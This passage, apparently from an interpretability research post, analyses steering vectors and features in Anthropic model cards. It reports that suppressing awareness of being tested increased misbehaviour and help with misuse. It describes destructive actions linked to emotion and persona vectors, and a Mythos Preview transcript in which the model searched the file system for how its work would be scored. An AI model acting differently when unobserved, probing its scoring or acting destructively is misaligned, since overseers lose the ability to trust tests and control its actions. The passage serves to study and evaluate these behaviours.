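| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ten single features, four contrastive vectors | fake content, fiction, simulations and others | no | awareness of tests explains part of the good behaviour |
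| Claude Opus 4.5 | several single features, four contrastive vectors | features that separate transcripts with and without awareness of tests | no | the effect is weaker than in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, awareness of tests | three contrastive vectors | none for these vectors | no | suppressing awareness modestly increases some misbehaviour |
| Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions | emotion vectors, persona vectors, single features | "unsafe and risky code" and others | no | several vectors change how often the model acts destructively |

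The contrastive vectors are differences in means, some from a single pair of prompts. None of the cards breaks a contrastive vector into features and then steers with their sum. Some of the features for Sonnet 4.5 were chosen because they pointed in similar directions to the contrastive vectors, but this doesn't show that those features account for what the vectors do. So bad reconstructions don't affect the cards' results, but those results also don't show whether good reconstructions are possible.

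The two explanations of the misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 lead to different predictions. If steering works by suppressing awareness of tests, it should have little effect in scenarios that the model doesn't take for tests. If the vectors also suppress ethical behaviour, steering should cause misbehaviour there too. In the card's scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time and steering didn't lead to any misbehaviour, which fits the awareness explanation. But in scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned tests every time, and steering raised misbehaviour only to a few percent of 50 prompts, perhaps one or two cases. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence for the awareness explanation.

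Anthropic also looked at whether the features matter without steering. It sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether the activations of four of the features predicted which responses would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention tests, the activations predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to have some role in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain only a small part of the variation.

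*Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of tests made it somewhat more likely to help with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. The first explanation is much more worrying. Steering the model on real requests, rather than ones written as tests, would help to decide between them.

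According to the same post, steering made Opus 4.6 say less about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness, at least on some measures. It would be a strong safety claim to say that the model still behaves well when it doesn't know it's being tested, but this requires evidence that steering removed the knowledge. If steering mostly removed the remarks, good behaviour under steering is much weaker evidence for this claim.

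Anthropic suppressed three contrastive vectors at every layer of Mythos Preview, for awareness of tests, awareness of monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. The model then misbehaved moderately more, mostly by helping users with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic also built a separate vector to detect awareness of tests, and found it noisy and only weakly related to the descriptions from the model that puts activations into words. At least one of the two methods must be measuring something other than awareness of tests much of the time, which is a reason not to rely on a vector's name alone.

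The analysis of destructive actions used emotion vectors and persona vectors, with names like "peaceful" and "cautious". Anthropic made the emotion vectors from stories about characters who feel an emotion. It made the persona vectors with a method it developed in 2025, which compares the model's activations when it is prompted to act with different personalities. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often, as one would expect from the vectors' names. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, which Anthropic found somewhat unexpected.

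Unsteered transcripts support these results. Just before a destructive action, the positive emotion vectors tended to be more active, and the cautious personas less active, than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. We can therefore be fairly confident that these directions are related to the behaviour, but we know less about why. The "peaceful" vector might work through calm, or through some other property of the stories, such as characters who have nothing left to decide. Decomposing the vector could suggest candidates like this, and removing them from the vector one at a time would test them.

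### What a partial explanation is good for

A feature list can be useful long before it passes the full protocol. Anthropic searched a sample of Mythos Preview's training transcripts for ones where SAE features related to deception, cheating or distress were unusually active. Another Claude model grouped the results and discarded groups where, for instance, Mythos Preview was only reading about the topic. Researchers then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. The transcript includes the commands it ran, so anyone reading it can confirm the search without trusting the label.

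Claims about the model's state of mind need more care. In its later card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. The transcript can show that the model acted recklessly, but not that it knew its actions were transgressive. Mythos Preview's refusals under strong steering are some evidence for a similar claim about that model, since they show that a feature active during the bad behaviour can also lead the model to object to it.

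A bad decomposition doesn't weaken a safety claim that depends only on the measured effect of the original vector, v. If a developer tests v on a wide range of prompts and then deploys it, those tests also cover the unlabelled features and the reconstruction error, since both are part of v. Similarly, Anthropic observed that none of the steering it tried on the 100 scenarios made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering, which was about 11% of the time. This result doesn't depend on any label being right, but it applies only to the edits Anthropic tried, and some other direction might do worse.

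However, measured effects can go out of date. Anthropic found that the effects of steering with individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's later training, and many of its steering experiments used early versions of the model. For Sonnet 4.5, it checked that the SAE still worked on other versions of the model by confirming that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. This shows that the SAE still fits the activations, but not that each feature still has the same effect. A developer who relies on a vector or its explanation should repeat the steering tests on the version that people will use.
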